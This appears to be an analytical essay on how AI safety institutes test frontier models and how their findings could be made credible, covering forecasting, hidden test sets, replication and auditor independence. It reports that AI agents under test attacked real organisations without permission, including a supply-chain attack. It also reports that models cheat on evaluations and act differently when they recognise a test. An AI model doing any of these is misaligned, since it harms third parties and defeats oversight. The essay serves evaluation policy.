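*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compares the hacking skills of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those of older American closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

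The testers also ran the models in a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

The estimated gap varies by test. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best hackers even at release, so it trailed the best models by more than seven months on that test. The figure for 2025 came from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether the gap has narrowed. The gap also depends on which skills a tester counts. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older.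 It had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. These estimates can all be true, but a forecaster who predicted only that "open models will be about six months behind" could later pick whichever number suited her, so a forecast that outsiders can score has to name the tests, the comparison and the date.

AISI said its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. AISI could have been bolder and stated the probability that an open model would match Mythos Preview on the same 70 tasks by the end of November 2026.

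### A scorecard of four forecasts

Suppose an institute registers four forecasts about a new model and the field around it. The forecasts and outcomes in the table are invented.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders publish a way past the model's safeguards within 30 days | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| At the end of the year, open models trail by seven months or less on AISI's 70 tasks | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
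| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames an attack on misuse of the model within six months | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| An open model completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack within a year | 0.1 | Yes | 0.81 |

The squared errors add up to 0.95, so the Brier score, which is their average, is about 0.24. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

That score looks poor, but four forecasts are weak evidence about the institute. Almost all of the error comes from the last forecast, which gave a 10% chance that an open model would complete the attack. If none had, the score would have been 0.04, which looks excellent. But events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Even if all four probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the institute would score this badly or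 worse about 24% of the time. Luck can also make an institute look better than it is. If each event really had a 50% chance, the same forecasts would still beat the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50% in five of the sixteen possible outcomes.

An institute would need at least dozens of forecasts, and more to judge how well it handles low probabilities. An institute could make that many. AISI has evaluated more than 30 models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, so three forecasts for each would have made about 90. But forecasts about the same model tend to be wrong together, so they would provide less evidence than 90 independent ones.

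The institute could also inflate its record with easy forecasts. If outsiders break 95% of new models within 30 days, anyone can forecast 95% every time and expect a score of about 0.05 without knowing anything about each model. A fair test would therefore compare the institute with a forecaster who always gives the past frequency, much as the hurricane centre compares itself with a simple statistical model.

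### Warnings that erase their own evidence

Nobody can build a forecasting record for the claims that matter most, such as that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, because there would be no cases to count and everyone would be trying to prevent them. A good record on jailbreaks isn't much evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes either. Getting past a model's refusals is only one step towards a biological weapon. The attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill and time, and a forecaster who is good at judging the first step may be bad at judging the others.

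A successful warning prevents the event that would have confirmed it. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. If no attack follows, nobody can show whether the fixes prevented one. Pandemic modellers have the same difficulty with lockdowns.

AISI's estimate of the gap is mainly useful for showing defenders how long they have before open models match today's best hacking abilities without the safeguards. If hospitals and companies use those months to fix their systems, the attacks may never come, and AISI will look alarmist.

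An institute can keep evidence of the intermediate step more easily than a pandemic modeller can, because developers can reproduce a weakness in a safeguard and testers can attack it again after the repair. The institute could show that it finds real faults by publishing a count of the weaknesses that testers found, developers reproduced and a second test confirmed as fixed. Whether anyone would have exploited them would remain a matter of judgement.

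### Publishing the tools but not the answers

Inspect, software that AISI released to the public in April 2024, is AI testing's closest equivalent to the code that let outsiders rerun Imperial's epidemic model. It sends tasks to a model, handles errors and logs the model's inputs and answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, and in June 2026 it published more of the software behind its own evaluations, according to the AISI blog. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun the test the same way, as long as the tasks are public too.

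Publishing the tasks is the difficult part, because an AI developer who has the test questions can train a model on the answers. The model then does well on the test without having the skill the test measures. This may happen by accident, since developers collect training text from all over the web. A bank that has read the Fed's formula still has to rearrange its loans to exploit it.

Canada's AI safety institute recommends that testers keep part of every test private, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. Suppose an institute writes 500 questions, publishes 400 and keeps 100 private. A model then gets 90% of the public questions right but only 70% of the equally hard private ones. Luck seldom moves a score on 100 questions by more than about nine points, so the 20-point gap suggests that the developer trained on the public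 questions. The Canadian paper argues that testers need to withhold a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate thousands of imitations. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

Hidden questions raise the same problem as secret bank models, and the same partial remedies would help. Cleared inspectors could check the questions, and the institute could publish each set once it is no longer in use.

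Some findings are too dangerous to publish, so the Canadian guidance varies what is disclosed by reader. The developer gets detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, because it has to fix them. Governments and other trusted bodies can see sensitive material under controlled access. The public gets the test's purpose, method, limits and results, without details that would help an attacker. Under this scheme, CAISI could publish total scores again.

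The public version should also include the uncertainty in the scores. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% range for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%. A rival model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, so a headline that one country's model "beats" another's by four points could mislead.

AISI has reported a serious failure of its own. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents it was testing took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI published an incident report, then an account of its security changes, and in October an analysis of why the model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (one made through software the victims rely on). Slovic's asymmetry suggests that such news loses more trust than a quiet year earns, so an institute that cared only about its reputation would have been tempted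 to say nothing. The disclosure is good evidence of honesty in this case, though outsiders can't tell whether there were other incidents that AISI didn't disclose. Unlike a bad weather forecast, which doesn't cause the storm, a badly contained test of a dangerous model can itself do harm.

### Repeating each other's tests

Outside checks exposed Argentina's false price index and vindicated the temperature record. Other institutes are the natural outside checkers for AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. That winter, British and American testers jointly examined an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested how AI agents handle fraud, hacking and sensitive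 information.

Institutes produce more convincing evidence when they design their own tests and then compare results, as AISI and CAISI in effect did with GLM-5.2's hacking ability. If two institutes run the same tasks on the same software, a fault in the tasks will give both the same wrong answer. Models can also sometimes distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. Repeating the test does not solve this, because the second institute may get the same misleading behaviour.

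In July 2026 the network issued its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which would make several kinds of manipulation harder. It describes preregistration as best practice, with testers documenting, reviewing and approving their experiments before starting work on the model. It also asks them to record every setting they tried and dropped, and to keep complete logs instead of only averages.

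The guidance's most useful rule is to tune the instructions given to a model on different questions from those used for the published score. A tester normally has to adjust the instructions to get the best out of a model, but if she tries 20 wordings on the same 100 questions and reports the best result, luck alone can raise the score by several points. She could do this for the model she favours and use a single wording for its rival, without falsifying anything. Under the rule, she splits the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, she might use 5 to explore, about 150 to tune the instructions, and the remaining 45 once, for the score she publishes. Anyone with her records can check that she followed this procedure.

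The guidance also warns that models cheat. They may search for the answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A high score may therefore mean that a model found a loophole, and a second institute can check this only by reading the logs.

However, the document leaves out most of what CAISI's critics dispute. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of safeguards, such as the jailbreak comparison that made DeepSeek look bad, or of agents, such as the hijacking experiments. It also gives no guidance on interpreting results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents come next.

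Politics also limits replication. The American institute said in February that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST (2026)), which is ordinary for a government body but unlikely to reassure a Chinese company. China has its own institute, outside the network. If it ran the same tests on the same Chinese models and got similar scores, that would answer the charge of bias better than a replication by another allied institute. The weights are public, so there is no technical barrier. American closed models are harder to check because a second institute needs the company's permission.

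### Access and money

The Weather Service has its own radars, and the Fed can order a bank to hand over its loan data, but AISI's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with their developers. CEPA says AISI has reached such agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

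The EU has partly adopted access by rule. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed by January, and that the duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators.

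Britain could make access to a model a condition of selling it there. Such a law would not have settled the dispute of September 2026, because the companies would have faced a British legal duty and a contrary request from the White House. Companies that benefit from free bug-hunting may also share more voluntarily than a law could force them to. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that after the White House backed down, the British government was preparing to call for international regulation, which would avoid the conflict if the United States agreed to it.

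An institute can protect itself without any new powers by publishing a list of the models it asked to test, noting when it got access to each or that it did not. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for auditors, who would draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Readers could also compare the list with the published results, which would partly answer the charge of selective release.

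Money is a smaller problem for AISI than for its American counterpart. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The money comes from government, so a harsh finding about a company does not threaten the institute's income, but the institute does depend on ministers. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Her two roles give the institute's findings a hearing at the top of government, but they also mean one person may help shape a policy and assess the risks that justify it.

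### What happens when a model fails?

A bank supervisor can report a bank's weakness more freely if money is ready to rescue it. An unsafe AI model needs repair, delay or restricted access, and at present the developer decides which. Repair worked for GPT-5, while Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it judged the model too dangerous to release. In both cases the company bore the burden of acting on the findings, though nothing obliged it to.

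Open models have no equivalent backstop after release. AISI points out that anyone can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Only the defenders can act, by fixing their systems before somebody uses the model against them. The closest substitute is therefore money and engineers for hospitals, power companies and other likely targets. Some of Britain's £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and public services may go towards this.

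If a government has no plan for responding to bad news, its safety institute has the same reason to soften findings as European bank supervisors had in 2011. There is no sign that AISI has softened anything, but advance commitments would give sceptics less reason for suspicion. Companies could state which test results would make them delay a release, and the government could state which results would trigger emergency help for defenders. The American government currently leaves this to the industry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that worried companies have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

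### Who should choose the testers?

Several American proposals would give most of the testing to private assessors, partly because of concerns about political control of agencies. They differ mainly over who picks the assessors and who pays them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Garcia and Siegel Singh, responds to the complaint that companies now either test their own models or choose the firm that does. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Assigning auditors is the strongest part of the plan because companies could no longer reward lenient firms with repeat business.

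Voluntary participation is the scheme's weakest part, since a company that expects a bad result can stay out. The American bank stress test of 2009 was convincing partly because the 19 largest firms all had to take it. The scheme could still work if large customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

A harder objection is that the clearinghouse would also be federal. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and a president who could dismiss the clearinghouse's head could influence which auditors get the sensitive jobs. Their best reply is that politicians would find it harder to manipulate the findings of several private firms than those of one agency, which is plausible if the assignments are random and public.

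The closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Critics attack it from opposite sides. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), there is reason to suspect pressure on the board "to turn a blind eye on the largest audit firms". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the board can in effect tax every listed company and spend the money with little oversight. The law requires the board to publish a report on each inspection, more than 150 a year, so outsiders can see whether its findings on the biggest firms suddenly become more lenient. An AI clearinghouse should have the same rule.

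A second memo, Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), covers the classified American testing process. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models cross it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI companies, but they depend on the government whose judgement they would be checking, and the public would still see very little.

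Brundage and colleagues propose a rival plan in which private auditors examine whole companies, including models the public never sees, and state how much confidence each audit deserves on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the auditor spends a few weeks with the system and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, it gathers its own evidence over several months and can detect sloppy practice or cherry-picked test results. The top two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and nobody can carry them out yet. The cost would be roughly $300,000 to several million dollars a year.

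The scale would be useful to government institutes too, because it would stop readers from treating a three-week test as proof that a system is safe. The paper warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may end up rubber-stamping them. It suggests that insurers or a regulator's fund might pay instead, but recommends no particular model until there is more research. It also calls for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, and that body would be open to the criticisms the PCAOB already gets. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the plan, although that does not make it wrong.

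Other plans divide the roles differently. A scheme proposed in Tech Policy Press would have companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. A draft American bill would have states license the auditors and require two audits a year, but it specifies little about what the audits should cover, according to the software company Airia. A poorly chosen scope can make audits ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Singapore already accredits testers, but its scheme covers companies that test AI applications for business customers, not examiners of the most powerful models.

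Private auditors would not escape accusations of capture either. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. METR says it takes no funding from the leading companies, but an Anthropic employee had recently joined it. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community is small and that people who have built these models are good at testing them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and funding for higher-level audits from a source other than the company. Government institutes could adopt the same rule for their staff, though the field employs only a few hundred specialists, and a long ban would make them even harder to hire.
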